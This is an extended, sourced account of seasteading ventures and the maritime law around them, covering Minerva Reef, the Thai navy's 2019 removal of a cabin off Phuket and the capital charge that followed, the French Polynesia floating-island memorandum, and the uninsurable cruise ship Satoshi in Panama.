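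The 1958 definition of an island may yet decide how much sea Tonga can claim around the reefs, because UNCLOS repeats it in article 121. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled against China over reefs and artificial islands in the South China Sea. Conan reported that the same reasoning would deprive Minerva of its 200-mile zone and perhaps even of its 12-mile belt. Maisema (2016), a Fijian official, writes in *Delimitation of Maritime Boundaries Between Neighbouring States* that the reefs have no effect on the existing boundary if they are low-tide elevations, but that Tonga could claim much of the surrounding sea and seabed if they are islands. Tonga had already treated them as islands in 2014, when it measured a continental shelf claim from the reefs.

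In February 2020, Matangi Tonga's *Fiji wants talks over Minerva Reef territorial dispute* (2020) reported that Fiji's foreign ministry might invite Tonga to talks. Tonga called the dispute a "misunderstanding". By May 2022 the two countries had still not agreed on a sea boundary.

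## How did Thailand remove the seastead off Phuket?

In April 2019 the Thai navy removed a small floating cabin from the Andaman Sea, ten days after it first sent an aircraft to look for it. Tonga had to build islands in 1972 because it had no other legal hold on a reef so far from its coast, but Thailand had an exclusive economic zone and, under article 60 of UNCLOS, the right to decide who could build there. It could therefore have treated the cabin simply as an unauthorised structure. The navy relied on its powers in the zone, and Thailand had a good case for the removal. But the navy also accused the occupants of a crime against Thailand's sovereignty that carries the death penalty, and the case for that charge was poor.

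### A cabin on a floating column

The eight-sided cabin was about six metres wide. It stood on a spar, a 20-metre steel column that floated upright, and ropes anchored it to the seabed. Solar panels supplied electricity, and a phone mast on the nearest island provided internet access. Doherty (2019), in *How Two Seasteaders Wound Up Marked for Death*, a sympathetic feature in the libertarian magazine Reason, puts the cost of the whole project at $150,000.

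The project grew out of an idea that Rüdiger Koch, a German engineer, began promoting on a Seasteading Institute web forum in 2018. Koch was mainly interested in space and wanted to build a cable loop more than 1,000 miles long that would launch payloads with electromagnets. Its workers would need somewhere to live at sea. His venture, Ocean Builders, had the spar built on Phuket. Chad Elwartowski, an American software engineer who had retired on his bitcoin gains, and his Thai partner Supranee Thepdet, who also calls herself Nadia Summergirl, offered to live on the first unit and publicise it. Thai fishing boats towed it out to sea, and the couple began living there on 2 February 2019.

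They depended heavily on the shore. Koch's sailboat carried them and their supplies, and their machine for making fresh water worked only in the last week. Elwartowski told Doherty he had spent no more than a couple of weeks aboard in total. He also said a seastead 200 nautical miles out would have to be "like a Mars mission", with spare parts for everything.

The couple's responsibility for the platform is less clear. After the navy acted, Ocean Builders said the couple were volunteers who had no part in its design, funding or location (Sakoot, *Manhunt launched for American over 'seastead' fiasco*, 2019). Yet Elwartowski spoke of "our plan" when he explained the business to a local newspaper (The Phuket News, *American, Thai partner in hiding, fearful of charges for seastead*, 2019). ABB's *Building ocean ambitions*, a later company profile, names him as one of Ocean Builders' three founders.

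Elwartowski told the newspaper that he had consulted a lawyer in Phuket about opening a company. He said she told him that he did not need to register a business because the platform was in international waters, and assured him that the Thai government would not object. He later said in DSM Observer's *Seasteading provides an illuminating look at interpretation of law* that the local harbour master and a few other lawyers had told the group it was free to build homes beyond 12 nm. Nobody else has confirmed these conversations. If the advisers did say this, they overlooked the rules on structures in the EEZ.

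The group planned to start selling 20 more units on 15 April and then approach the government. Elwartowski described a "Catch 22" in which only the highest-level officials could give permission, but they would not see anyone who had nothing to show them. He claimed that 69 people were interested, according to The Nation's *Couple flee after Phuket authorities target their sea home* (2019), but Doherty found that nobody had paid. The first cabin was eventually to go to a local university for marine research.

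The navy gave the platform's position as 7°29.37′ N, 98°34.91′ E. Ocean Builders published coordinates about 260 metres away, which appear in Bangkok Post's *Tempest in a seastead*, so the two sides agreed on where the platform was. The Phuket News measured 14.8 nm (27.5 km) from the navy's position to the island of Racha Noi in the west and 13.6 nm (25.2 km) to Bida Nok in the north-east. Other reports gave distances from 12 to 24 nm, often because they measured from different places.

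Thailand measures its territorial sea here from straight baselines, which join points on the outer islands, so distances to islands alone do not show whether the cabin was inside it. The Government of Thailand's *Announcement of the Office of the Prime Minister* (1970) lists the points. The cabin was about 14 nm from the nearest line, which runs from Ko Kai to Bida Nok, and was therefore outside the territorial sea but inside both the contiguous zone and the EEZ. The listed coordinates put Bida Nok itself nearly 15 nm away, a little farther than the newspaper's figure. The Phuket News' editorial *Phuket Opinion* (2019) suggested that the navy could have relied on lines between outlying islands to place the cabin in territorial waters. A line through Racha Noi might have achieved that, but Thailand's published baseline runs closer to Phuket.

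### Ten days in April

The navy issued its own chronology on 19 April, and *Navy in motion to remove Phuket seastead* (The Phuket News, 2019) compared it with earlier reports. The table follows the navy's chronology up to 17 April and press reports after that.

| Date (2019) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 April | A navy aircraft goes out to locate the platform. |
| 13 April | The patrol ship Tor 991 inspects it and finds nobody aboard. Officials hold a press conference and start checking local firms that may have built it. |
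| 15 April | The navy files a complaint against Elwartowski with the Wichit police in Phuket, under section 119 of the Criminal Code. |
| 17 April | By this date immigration police have revoked Elwartowski's visa and blacklisted him. Officials inspect the boatyard. |
| 20 April | The navy returns with reporters but postpones the removal. |
| 22 April | About 300 personnel and three ships take the platform apart and bring it to Phuket. |

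Press reports of the complaint differ from the navy's account. The Phuket News dated it to 12 April, and the Bangkok Post to 13 April. Both said the navy had also accused Supranee, but the navy's statement names only Elwartowski. If the earliest date is right, the navy accused the couple of a capital crime before any of its ships had inspected the platform. The Nation dated the first visit to the platform to 14 April, while Quartz's *Seasteading cabin could bring bitcoin couple death penalty* described the 20 April visit as if it were the first.

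Elwartowski told Doherty by email that the couple were ashore for Songkran, the Thai new year festival, when they saw a television station's website describe the project as a threat to national security (Doherty 2019, *Thai Government Takes Over Seastead Near the Thai Coast*). He later said they left Thailand within about 24 hours of learning what the navy intended. Police were still looking for them on Phuket on 17 April, and on 23 April police said they had traced a mobile phone to Tarutao, an island near the Malaysian border.

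The navy wanted to keep the platform intact as evidence. On 20 April it postponed the removal to wait for the developer's advice on how to dismantle the platform without damage, the Bangkok Post reported. Two days later, crews separated the cabin from the spar and loaded it onto a landing craft, HTMS Mannai. HTMS Rin towed the spar to Phuket's deep-sea port, arriving at about 9.30 that evening. South China Morning Post's *‘Seasteading’ couple Nadia Summergirl and Chad Elwartowski face arrest warrants* called the ships "three frigates", which exaggerates the operation. Thai Examiner describes the Rin as a tugboat and says staff from the boatyard helped with the removal. Doherty estimates that the operation cost about $1 million, more than six times the price of the seastead.

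Much of the pressure on the project came on land. The navy said that the builder, Phuket Premier Boatyard, had no factory licence and that officials had ordered it to stop work at once. The provincial industry chief was more cautious, saying on 19 April that the company's documents were in order, that officials had yet to examine its factory permit, and that it faced no charges (The Phuket News, *Police open door to no death penalty charge over Phuket seastead case*, 2019). Koch left by sailing boat for Singapore. Supranee could not safely return to her family, and Elwartowski wrote on Facebook that this worried him more than losing the cabin. Building farther offshore would not have changed this, because the builders, the visas and the family were all within Thailand's reach.

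### The case runs out

Some of the officials handling the case doubted the section 119 charge from the start. Lieutenant Colonel Siriwat Inyim, the police investigator, said on 19 April that he would ask prosecutors for a much lesser charge if he found no evidence of a threat to national security. Four days later, the provincial police chief told a press conference that the couple were wanted under arrest warrants, then said that there was not yet a warrant for Elwartowski and that police would not seek one for Supranee. Both statements are in The Phuket News' *Hunt continues for seastead couple* (2019).

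In May immigration officials added a charge of leaving the kingdom without clearing immigration. By 21 June a committee of provincial agencies had met six times about the case, but no one had been arrested. At the sixth meeting a senior prosecutor, Wanchat Choonhathanorm, told immigration, customs, industry and other offices to look for any charges they could bring under their own laws (*Phuket 'Seasteading' case stumbles along as Chad and Nadia get married*, The Phuket News, 2019). Officials seem to have been looking for a crime that fit the facts better.

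In July, prosecutors planned to charge nine more people, including Koch and seven Thais, and police summoned the couple to appear on the 15th under threat of arrest warrants, according to Bangkok Post's *9 more accused of seasteading*. The couple were abroad by then, and no trial seems to have followed. The cabin and spar were held under guard at the port as evidence, and what happened to them afterwards is unclear.

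### The power to remove the cabin

Before the raid, Elwartowski argued that the platform lay beyond the territorial sea but inside the EEZ, so he was subject only to Thai laws on natural resources and customs. He was right about the location, but the Government of Thailand's *Royal Proclamation* (1981) also claims jurisdiction in the zone over "the establishment and use of artificial islands, installations and structures". The United Nations' *Thailand*, a list of the country's maritime legislation, records a separate EEZ proclamation for the Andaman Sea in 1988. The regional naval commander, Vice Admiral Sitthiporn Maskasem, cited both the 1981 proclamation and article 56 of UNCLOS, which has almost the same wording.

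Article 56 leaves the details to article 60, under which the cabin is best classed as an installation or structure. It was not much like a ship, since it had no engine and stayed at anchor. It was also not an artificial island on Oude Elferink's narrow definition, because nobody had piled up material on the seabed. Article 60 gives the coastal state control over an installation or structure only if it serves an economic purpose or may interfere with that state's rights in the zone.

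A private home might meet neither condition. After the raid, Ocean Builders described the occupants as "just a loving couple" who wanted to live free on the sea, but the cabin was also a prototype and a show home for 20 more that the company was about to sell. Elwartowski hoped these would lead to floating hotels and an underwater restaurant. The economic purpose is clear enough that Thailand did not need to show interference. The planned donation to a university would not have helped, because article 56 also gives the coastal state jurisdiction over marine research. A couple who anchored a cabin and sold nothing would be a better test of the gap in article 60.

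Thailand's evidence of interference was weaker. Officials said that the platform obstructed a route for ships carrying oil to Phuket and had no navigation lights, and Deputy Prime Minister Wissanu Krea-ngam said it was near a drilling site. Ocean Builders answered that the platform had a bright anchor light and a registered AIS beacon, which transmits a vessel's position to others nearby, and that fishing captains waved as they passed. Elwartowski said on 15 April that the beacon was still transmitting. Article 60 refers to interference with the coastal state's own rights, such as fishing or drilling, which is not quite the same as a general hazard to shipping. One cabin probably interfered with very little, although the words "may interfere" would have given Thailand a stronger case once 20 others surrounded it.

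Calling the platform a ship would not have protected it either, because it had no flag and so no state could have objected on its behalf. Tom W. Bell, a law professor who advises such projects, told Doherty that he would have warned against putting any structure at sea without a flag, even in international waters.

Thailand therefore had the right to decide whether the cabin could be there, and so had a good argument for removing it. But UNCLOS does not set out a procedure for removing an unauthorised structure, so the navy also needed a procedure under Thai law, and that part of its case was weaker.

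Thai officials often stressed that the cabin stood in the contiguous zone. But the Government of Thailand's *Royal Proclamation establishing the Contiguous Zone of the Kingdom of Thailand* (1995) claims only the enforcement powers that article 33 of UNCLOS allows, and no power over construction.

The navy also cited the Navigation in Thai Waters Act of 1913, saying that the owner should have removed the object within 30 days under the act and that, since he had not, the navy and the marine office would do so. The Phuket News pointed out that the navy did not give the date of the deadline or say whether anyone had ordered the owner to act. The removal came ten days after the first flight, so the 30 days could have run out only if they began much earlier, perhaps with the launch in February, when no official had yet complained.

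It is also unclear whether the 1913 act applied to the cabin. The Government of Thailand's English text defines "Thai waters" as waters under Thai sovereignty and extends the term to the contiguous zone for only eight sections. The navy does not seem to have named the section it was using. It may have meant the rule that requires a harbour master's permit for construction, but that rule covers "seas inside Thai territorial waters", according to FAO's *Navigation in Thai Territorial Waters Act (No. 14)* (1992), a summary of a later amendment.

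These difficulties may help to explain the criminal complaint. Once the navy had filed it, the cabin became evidence that the authorities could guard and seize, and the marine office warned boats to keep away for that reason. The Phuket News said in an editorial that the officers had never wanted an execution and "were just looking for the legal right to have the structure removed". No official admitted this, but it would explain why the navy filed a capital charge and then waited two days to avoid damaging the cabin.

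Ocean Builders threatened to take Thailand to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Wissanu replied that the government would be glad of a lawsuit, according to The Nation's *Thailand ready to face sea-home builder in court*. He had little to fear from one, because the tribunal mainly hears disputes between states, and a platform without a flag had no state to sue for it. The United States, Elwartowski's country, is not a party to UNCLOS, and its embassy said only that it was giving him appropriate assistance. Thailand had also excluded disputes about military activities from compulsory settlement when it ratified the convention in 2011, according to the treaty database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual-property agency. Its lawyers could have argued that this exclusion covered the naval operation.

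### The sovereignty charge

Section 119 of the Criminal Code, in the translation that The Nation printed, applies to anyone who acts with the intention to bring the country or any part of it under the sovereignty of a foreign state, or "to deteriorate the independence of the state". The penalty is death or life imprisonment.

The couple did not do the first. They were not acting for a foreign state, and an unrecognised community on a platform would not have been a foreign state itself. The sea beneath them was not part of Thailand either, because no state is sovereign over its EEZ.

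The navy relied on the second intention. Rear Admiral Vithanarat Kochaseni said that the couple had declared themselves beyond the courts and laws of every country, including Thailand, and had encouraged others to do the same. He saw this as "deteriorating Thailand's independence" (Wongcha-um, 2019, *Thai Navy Tows Home Of Fugitive American Seasteader*). The argument has some merit, because a village that denied Thailand's authority over structures would have defied a right that Thailand held. But denying Thailand one of its powers in the EEZ would not make the country less independent, any more than an unlicensed oil rig would. Prosecutors would also have had to prove that the couple intended this result. Elwartowski could have replied that he planned to ask the tourism ministry for permission, which suggests that he did not reject the government's authority.

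Elwartowski had a good argument that he had not done what section 119 forbids, but his main defence was weaker. He argued that Thai territorial law, including the law he was accused of breaking, did not apply beyond 12 nm. Distance did not protect him from prosecution, however. Article 60 introduces its list of laws, from customs to immigration, with the word "including", so a court might well extend the list to crimes. States also usually apply national-security offences beyond their own territory, and section 7 of the Thai code applies them to acts committed abroad. The police seem to have been taking this approach. The Thaiger's *Phuket's seastead couple remain elusive* reports that they were waiting for the Attorney-General's office to join the investigation because the alleged crime had taken place outside Thai territory.

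The authorities also contradicted one another about whether the platform was in Thai territory. The Nation's *Phuket's "seastead" couple face second summons* (2019) reports that the immigration charge was based on the couple having left the kingdom by going more than 12 nm offshore to live on the platform. In July a vice admiral at the maritime enforcement centre insisted that the same spot was under Thai sovereignty. The immigration officials had the better view. Thailand's 2019 maritime-interests act includes artificial islands and structures in the country's "maritime zone", but in the translation from the Government of Thailand (2022) that zone also includes the high seas, so it cannot mean national territory.

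### Did talk of autonomy bring the navy?

The cabin stood in the Andaman Sea for ten weeks before anyone in authority objected. Supranee told Doherty that the group had taken parts of it past Thai navy vessels three times without any response. Khaosod English's *Phuket Cops Hunting Down Thai American Seasteaders* (2019) reports that officials acted after they found an online video in which the couple described living at sea. Bangkok Post's *Navy to remove 'seasteading' floating home off Phuket coast* quotes Vice Admiral Sitthiporn, who said at a briefing on 17 April that the complaint rested on evidence that the couple had "publicly invited people on social media" to stay there. It also quotes the deputy governor's view that Elwartowski wanted to set up an independent nation through legal loopholes. Doherty concludes that the navy objected to the idea behind the cabin and would probably never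 have noticed the cabin itself.

The claim to autonomy explains the charge better than it explains the removal. The navy acted three days before 20 more cabins were due to go on sale, and officials repeatedly cited those plans. The provincial police chief mentioned the other units when he called the project a "new form of threat". In a statement on 19 April, the navy warned that the problem would spread and become hard to resolve if nobody corrected it. A government could have the same worry about an unlicensed housing estate near a shipping route, whatever its owners' politics. The two motives are hard to separate because the videos about freedom also advertised the project. If the couple had kept quiet, a single cabin might have lasted for months or years, but selling 20 more would have required publicity.

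Unlike Minerva's founders, the couple had not declared a country. Elwartowski said he had stated several times on camera that he would not want to be a citizen of any seastead nation, and Ocean Builders denied planning an "independent state" or a micronation. But The Nation reported that the couple wanted to launch a new sovereign state, and in one of the videos Elwartowski said that governments "have a monopoly on land, but they don't have a monopoly on sea". An official who watched that could easily miss the difference between living outside a state's rules and founding a rival state. Ocean Builders made matters worse after the first reports by calling Thailand a military dictatorship on its website.

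The group was also inconsistent about publicity. Elwartowski told Doherty that local hostility to an earlier seasteading plan in French Polynesia had persuaded the group to keep a low profile until the platform was shown to work. Yet by early March the Seasteading Institute's president, Joe Quirk, had released the first of four films about it. Ocean Builders had therefore made its plans public without telling the Thai government, which was left to learn of them online.

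Patri Friedman, the Institute's founder, criticised the project within days. He wrote on Facebook that anyone who thought the high seas began at 12 nm had not "spent five minutes reading Wikipedia", and that even on the real high seas nobody could plant a flag and become independent. He explained that a vessel needs a flag and a fixed structure needs the coastal state's approval, and that people who have neither are left with "ZERO rights, other than what you yourself can enforce" against any state they bother. Friedman relied mostly on the contiguous zone, where Thailand's powers were narrow, but he was right that the structure needed approval, which the EEZ rules required. The seasteading movement was partly responsible for the mistake, since the Institute had stated in its publicity that international waters started 12 miles out, and Quirk was still using the phrase "international waters"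 on the day the navy towed the cabin away.

Friedman was gentler in his formal statement of 22 April, the Seasteading Institute's *Floating Islands Leader Urges Leniency for Offshore Couple* (2019). He said that the Institute was not involved in building or launching such projects, and compared the charge to prosecuting someone for a capital crime "for not registering their car". The comparison fits, because Thailand could properly require registration and remove an unregistered seastead, but failing to register it did not make the couple traitors. Ocean Builders seems to have accepted the need for registration, since it visited the government's offices first when it started again in Panama.

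## What happened when seasteaders asked a state for permission?

In January 2017 the Seasteading Institute signed an agreement with the government of French Polynesia, a French territory in the Pacific, to work towards a floating island in one of its lagoons. Thirteen months later the government announced that the agreement had expired and had never been a legal document. In Panama, the tourism ministry supported a plan by Ocean Builders, the company behind the cabin off Phuket, to anchor a cruise ship offshore as a floating town. But no insurer would cover the ship, and the company sold it before any residents moved in.

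By asking first, both groups avoided the naval intervention and criminal charges that followed the attempt off Phuket. But neither government granted the exemption the seasteaders most wanted, and neither needed to take drastic action to refuse it.

### From the open sea to a lagoon

In 2012 the Institute gave up on starting in the open ocean. "We didn't have a billion dollars to build a floating city," its executive director, Randolph Hencken, said in Reason's *Seasteading in Paradise*, so the Institute would have to deal with existing states. Joe Quirk, then its communications director, added that going straight to the high seas would be too risky for investors. A lagoon is much easier to build in. Global Construction Review's *San Francisco company plans floating city* reported that the Institute wanted a site behind a reef, which would protect the island from large waves. A lagoon is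 also clearly not in international waters, so building there avoided the legal question that got the couple off Phuket into trouble.

According to the World Economic Forum (2017), political unrest stalled an earlier plan for a floating community off Honduras in 2015. The next offer came from Marc Collins, a Tahitian businessman and former tourism minister. He had read that the Institute was looking for a host, and he wrote to Hencken in May 2016. Collins told him that French Polynesia had few cyclones, had seen no tsunami in a century, and had sheltered lagoons and an undersea fibre-optic cable. Nine seasteaders visited for ten days that September. Quirk said afterwards that he had not met "a single Polynesian who didn't like the idea". But Collins had arranged the meetings, and most were with mayors, ministers, businessmen and scientists.

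The Institute needed the consent of two governments to create a zone that would attract foreign entrepreneurs. French Polynesia's president and assembly control taxation, but the French government controls immigration and work visas.

### An agreement to reach an agreement

Jean-Christophe Bouissou, the housing minister, signed the memorandum of understanding in San Francisco on 13 January 2017 on behalf of President Édouard Fritch. It required the Institute to produce an economic analysis showing that the project would benefit French Polynesia and an assessment of its effects on the ocean and seabed. Once these were complete, the government would work with the Institute on a "special governing framework" for the islands, according to The Seasteading Institute's *Government of French Polynesia Signs Agreement with Seasteaders for Floating Island Project* (2017). The investors would pay for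 everything, including the studies.

The Seasteading Institute's memorandum with French Polynesia did not give it a right to build anything. Reason's *Seasteading Institute Comes to Agreement with French Polynesia About Developing a Seastead* called it "more an agreement to come to an agreement". In the draft quoted there, the two sides agreed to work together on a pilot project and to finish the legal work by the end of 2017. The special economic zone would have a part on land, the "Anchor Zone", and a part on the water. The project would follow French Polynesia's environmental standards, run on renewable energy and take no minerals from land or sea.

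Even if the lawyers had finished on time, the islands would have been far from independent. Hencken wrote that they would be part of French Polynesia and that "many French and French Polynesian laws will still apply". A private body would run the zone, which would have some unusual features, such as private arbitration of disputes. Hencken insisted that the project was not a "libertarian fantasy". But he also told Reason that if he only wanted to build floating infrastructure, he could do that in San Francisco Bay, and the project went to Tahiti for the exemptions from local law.

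### Blue Frontiers and its money

The Institute is a charity, so its supporters set up a company, Blue Frontiers, to build and manage the island. The Seasteading Institute's *Blue Frontiers* describes the two as independent but says they shared many staff, donors, investors and advisers. Collins became one of the company's managing directors.

The plan grew quickly. At the signing, the Institute expected the pilot to cost between $10 million and $50 million. Hencken then described two or three linked platforms for $30 million to $50 million. By early 2018 the design had twelve platforms totalling 7,500 square metres, a cost of $60 million and room for up to 300 residents, who were to move in during 2020. These figures, from ASEE Prism, a magazine for engineering educators, work out at $200,000 per resident, or $8,000 per square metre, excluding running costs.

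The company had not yet chosen an engineering firm. Philip Orton, an ocean engineer at the Stevens Institute of Technology who had no part in the project, told the magazine that everything was "hidden under the hood" and that an investor should be very sceptical. He thought a scheme on this scale would amount to "vacation homes for the wealthy" and do little for people losing land to the sea.

Nobody had promised the $60 million either. When Reason asked about funding after the signing, Quirk said some people were earnest about paying if they could get enough autonomy, but the seasteaders would not name them. Blue Frontiers hoped to raise part of the money by selling Varyon, a cryptocurrency that was also the islands' planned currency. It created a billion units, and a public presale in July 2018 raised about $600,000 in Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, according to RNZ, New Zealand's public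 broadcaster. That was 1% of the island's cost. The company later gave up on launching Varyon and refunded the buyers.

Some press coverage wrongly reported that the government had agreed to the project. ASEE Prism wrote that it had approved the island as a special economic zone, and PM Network's *Making Waves* (2018) reported that it had allowed Blue Frontiers to go ahead. Bouissou was still saying in February 2018 that the government had made no decision.

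### The lagoon at Atimaono

The dispute that ended the project began at the end of January 2018, when reports named the lagoon of Atimaono, on the south coast of Tahiti, as the site. Valentina Cross, an opposition member of the territorial assembly and a former mayor of the area, objected at once. She told a news conference that Tearii Alpha, the local mayor and a government minister, had not consulted anyone, including the local council on which she sat (RNZ's *Tahiti voice against floating island project* (2018)).

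The government began to retreat the next day. In RNZ's *Tahiti downplays floating islands reports* (2018), Bouissou said the government would take a position only once the studies were complete. But Hencken said the seasteaders had completed all the required studies in 2017. The government may have had the studies and not wanted to act on them, or it may not have thought they were good enough.

In mid-February Cross put up posters in the assembly, against its rules, and the session had to stop. "Don't touch our lagoon!" she told reporters, adding that the island was for "the rich billionaires of Silicon Valley" (RNZ's *Locals oppose Tahiti floating island project*). Fritch went to the township of Mataiea to address a public meeting, and by 20 February his party, Tapura Huiraatira, had ruled out any floating island at Atimaono, according to RNZ's *Tahiti's ruling party cooling over floating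 island project* (2018).

Officials also said that nothing had been signed. Moetai Brotherson, a pro-independence politician who represented part of the territory in the French National Assembly, pointed out that Bouissou himself had signed the memorandum. In a statement at the end of the month, the government instead argued that its deal with the Institute was not a legal document and had expired at the end of 2017, and said it hoped this would close the debate (RNZ's *French Polynesia sinks floating island project* (2018)). On Facebook, it called the agreement "obsolete" and accused the opposition of stirring people up (Baron's *Peter Thiel-founded floating-island plan sunk by the government of paradise?* (2018)).

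*Performing freedom* (Simpson, 2021), a geographer's study of Ocean Builders, reports that people living beside the lagoon feared losing access to it and to what they took from it. They also feared that the new zone might suspend tax and labour laws. Residents and fishermen formed separate associations against the island, and hundreds of people joined a demonstration.

They also had reasons to distrust large schemes. The government had repeatedly scaled back Mahana Beach, a huge resort, and Alexandre Le Quéré, a local radio host, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that it had left a bitter taste (article published by the World Economic Forum). *Polynesia in Review* (Clegg, Gonschor and colleagues, 2018) lists several investment projects that successive presidents had backed, none of which seemed to have brought in significant revenue, and calls the floating island "more eccentric" than the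 rest. Chris Muglia, the only leader of Blue Frontiers with long experience of working at sea, saw the problem early. He said islanders were used to people who arrived with a great idea, then disappeared for good.

The project came partly from Polynesians themselves. A Tahitian had started it, the president had supported it, and another Polynesian supporter, Pascal Erhel Hatuuku, had proposed floating islands of his own in 2004, according to The Seasteading Institute's *Conference Talks*. But the seasteaders had spent most of their effort on people with the authority to sign agreements. In February, when the project was already an election issue, Collins declined to attend a public meeting with opponents because he did not want to "politicise" it.

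### Misinformation, an election or a missed deadline?

The Seasteading Institute says that a small minority of French Polynesians spread misinformation about the project during an election to discredit Fritch. He easily won re-election, but the project was "postponed indefinitely" because of the dispute. A crash in cryptocurrency prices also hurt the project, and its backers got their remaining money back.

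The account places the election in 2017, but French Polynesia voted on 22 April and 6 May 2018. The correct date strengthens the Institute's case, because the government retreated about two months before the vote. But the election does not explain why the project was not revived afterwards. Fritch's party won 38 of the 57 seats in the assembly, and Cross's party, which came third, won eight. If Fritch had only been waiting for the campaign to end, he could have signed a new memorandum in June with little to fear from the opposition.

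The charge of misinformation is partly fair. Nobody had proposed an island solely for billionaires, and Hencken had said that many local laws would still apply. But the fear about tax and labour law was close to what the company planned. In its white paper for Varyon, Blue Frontiers promised zones with "substantial flexibility or exemptions in fiscal, customs, labor, permits" and other rules, according to Finance Magnates' *Varyon to Be Cryptocurrency of New Island Nations*. Nobody had published a draft law, so residents could not check which exemptions the company would get, and it was reasonable to assume that it would get the ones it was advertising.

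Falling cryptocurrency prices cannot explain why Tahiti turned Blue Frontiers down, because the government disowned the agreement in February 2018, before the token presale in July. They may explain why Blue Frontiers never built anywhere else.

The French government gave a more mundane explanation. In *Projet de ville flottante en Polynésie française* (2018), Saint-Paul, a member of the National Assembly, asked about the project's effect on wildlife. The ecology ministry replied in March 2019 that the memorandum had lapsed at the end of 2017 without notable legal or financial progress, and it left the decision on whether to continue to the Polynesian government. If the ministry was right, the project had already missed the deadline for its legal framework and had no money to build with a month before Cross spoke out.

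A missed deadline does not end a project that both sides still want, since they can quickly sign an extension. Hencken argued that there was "no need to renew" the agreement because the Institute had done the studies it required (Reason's *Seasteading Progress May Be Halted in French Polynesia*). The Institute had done its part, but the government had not created the special framework, which was its part of the agreement. Most likely, officials had neglected the framework during 2017, discovered in February that the island was losing them support on Tahiti's south coast, and used the expired date as an easy way to withdraw. They lost nothing by withdrawing, since Blue Frontiers had built nothing and employed few people locally.

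This was a poor result for the economic theory behind seasteading, which holds that governments will offer better terms to people who can easily leave. Hencken threatened to do so, saying that Blue Frontiers would take its "investment, resources, and talents" to a community that wanted them, and Quirk mentioned talks with other island nations. But a threat to leave works only if the host will lose something. Blue Frontiers spent the rest of 2018 talking to the government about other islands and atolls, but this did not lead to a seastead.

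### A cruise ship for Panama

Elwartowski and Supranee had spent time with the seasteaders in Tahiti before they tried building without permission off Phuket. After that failed, Ocean Builders went back to seeking permission. In 2019 it moved to Panama, where the government was willing to support its next product, the SeaPod, a house that stands on a column three metres above the water. Elmhirst's *Cruise control*, the fullest account of this period, describes a factory at Linton Bay on the Caribbean coast with about 30 engineers and mechanics. Work on the first prototype began in early 2020 but went slowly, and the chief executive, Grant Romundt, expected to make only two houses a month even after the prototype worked.

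As the pandemic bankrupted cruise lines, the company's three founders, Romundt, Koch and Elwartowski, took a short cut. In October 2020 they bought the *Pacific Dawn*, a 245-metre cruise ship with 777 cabins, for a reported $9.5 million. An industry insider told Elmhirst that it could have sold for more than $100 million before the pandemic. They renamed it the *Satoshi*, after the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin, and planned to anchor it permanently in the Gulf of Panama. Two tunnels on the water would link it to floating platforms for farming, manufacturing and parkland, with SeaPods around them. The first residents were to arrive in January 2021.

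Panama's tourism ministry liked the idea and told Elmhirst that it fitted the country's plan for sustainable tourism. Elwartowski promised residents that they would pay no tax on earnings from businesses based outside Panama. Panama does not generally tax foreign earnings on land either, so the government had given up very little.

Ocean Builders did ask Panama's maritime authority for one large favour, to classify the *Satoshi* as a non-seagoing vessel. That would have made insurance easier and freed the ship from about 32 of the 35 international maritime treaties that Panama had joined. Elwartowski hoped that Panama would let the owners take it off the shipping register and treat it as a floating residence. The authority replied that a vessel with an engine and a flag is seagoing (Cruise to Travel's *Satoshi, the first crypto ship, is sold for scrap*).

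The cabin off Phuket had none of a ship's freedoms. The *Satoshi*'s owners never meant to sail it again once it reached Panama, but it still had to meet all of a ship's obligations. They could have tried to remove the engines, but the 245-metre hull would then have been very hard to move to a friendlier country.

The combination made sewage difficult to dispose of. The ship could clean its waste water to drinking quality, but Panama still would not let it discharge any in Panamanian waters. The *Satoshi* would have had to sail 12 nautical miles out about every 20 days to empty its tanks, leaving its tunnels, platforms and neighbours behind.

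### How a ship without insurance loses its flag

The company announced in December 2020 that it could not get insurance. It needed protection and indemnity cover, which pays for a shipowner's liabilities to others, such as injured crew and passengers or people harmed by a spill. Large ships usually get this cover from mutual clubs of shipowners. Ocean Builders had looked for a club in the International Group, the main association of such clubs, according to Cruise Industry News' *Crypto Cruise Ship Project Dead; Ship Sold for Scrap* (2020). The closest it came to an offer was a $1 million premium for at most $5 million of cover, which the company said was far less than the law required.

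Romundt set out the consequences in a message to potential investors, which The Maritime Executive's *Satoshi Floating Community on Former Cruise Ship Sold for Scrap* (2020) reported. Without insurance the ship could not have a crew, and without a crew it would lose its class and its flag, along with any chance of running businesses on board. Each step follows from the way states and private bodies share the work of regulating ships:

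1. An owner who cannot cover injuries to the crew cannot lawfully employ one. The Maritime Labour Convention, for example, requires owners to hold financial security for seafarers who die, become disabled or are abandoned.
2. A ship without a crew cannot keep its class. Class is a certificate from a classification society, a private body that surveys hulls and machinery against technical standards. A cruise ship needs constant maintenance even at anchor, which is why the *Satoshi* carried about 40 crew with no passengers.
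3. A ship without class will normally lose its flag. Flag states rely on the societies' surveys to meet their duty of inspection under article 94 of UNCLOS.
4. A ship without a flag has no valid papers to show a port, a supplier or a customer.

This chain of events would have left the *Satoshi* as unprotected as the cabin off Phuket, without an order from any official. States require the insurance, but private insurers decide who gets it, and they do not have to give reasons or hear appeals.

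The insurers gave Romundt no reasons. "They just kept saying no," he told Elmhirst. Peter Harris, the captain who took the ship across the Atlantic, guessed that they were nervous about a bitcoin business and about a ship full of Americans, who might sue. The Seasteading Institute's *How the Grinch Stole the Cruise Ship* says that cover for the voyage to Panama had been easy to get and that only permanent mooring was impossible to insure, which suggests that the problem was the planned use and not the ship's condition. Insurers could price a cruise from centuries of claims at sea, but they had no claims history for a community living on an anchored thirty-year-old liner.

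### Would the *Satoshi* have worked with insurance?

Ocean Builders blamed "archaic big insurance companies" for stopping the *Satoshi*. It also complained that seasteaders and bitcoin enthusiasts, the people it was trying to help, had constantly attacked the project. Insurance problems did stop the ship, but judging by the figures, a lack of money would have stopped it soon afterwards.

Elmhirst reports that a cruise ship can cost up to $1 million a month to run, even in dock. The company offered cabins at $570 a month without a window, $629 with a sea view and $719 with a balcony. Filling all 777 cabins at those prices would have brought in between about $440,000 and $560,000 a month. Restaurants, shops and holiday lets would have had to cover the rest of the running costs. Koch admitted to Harris during the crossing that the cabins were not filling. Luke Parker, who had followed seasteading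 for years and had retired early on his bitcoin gains, was tempted but decided against a tiny cabin with no kitchen. He thought the cabins may have had very few potential customers.

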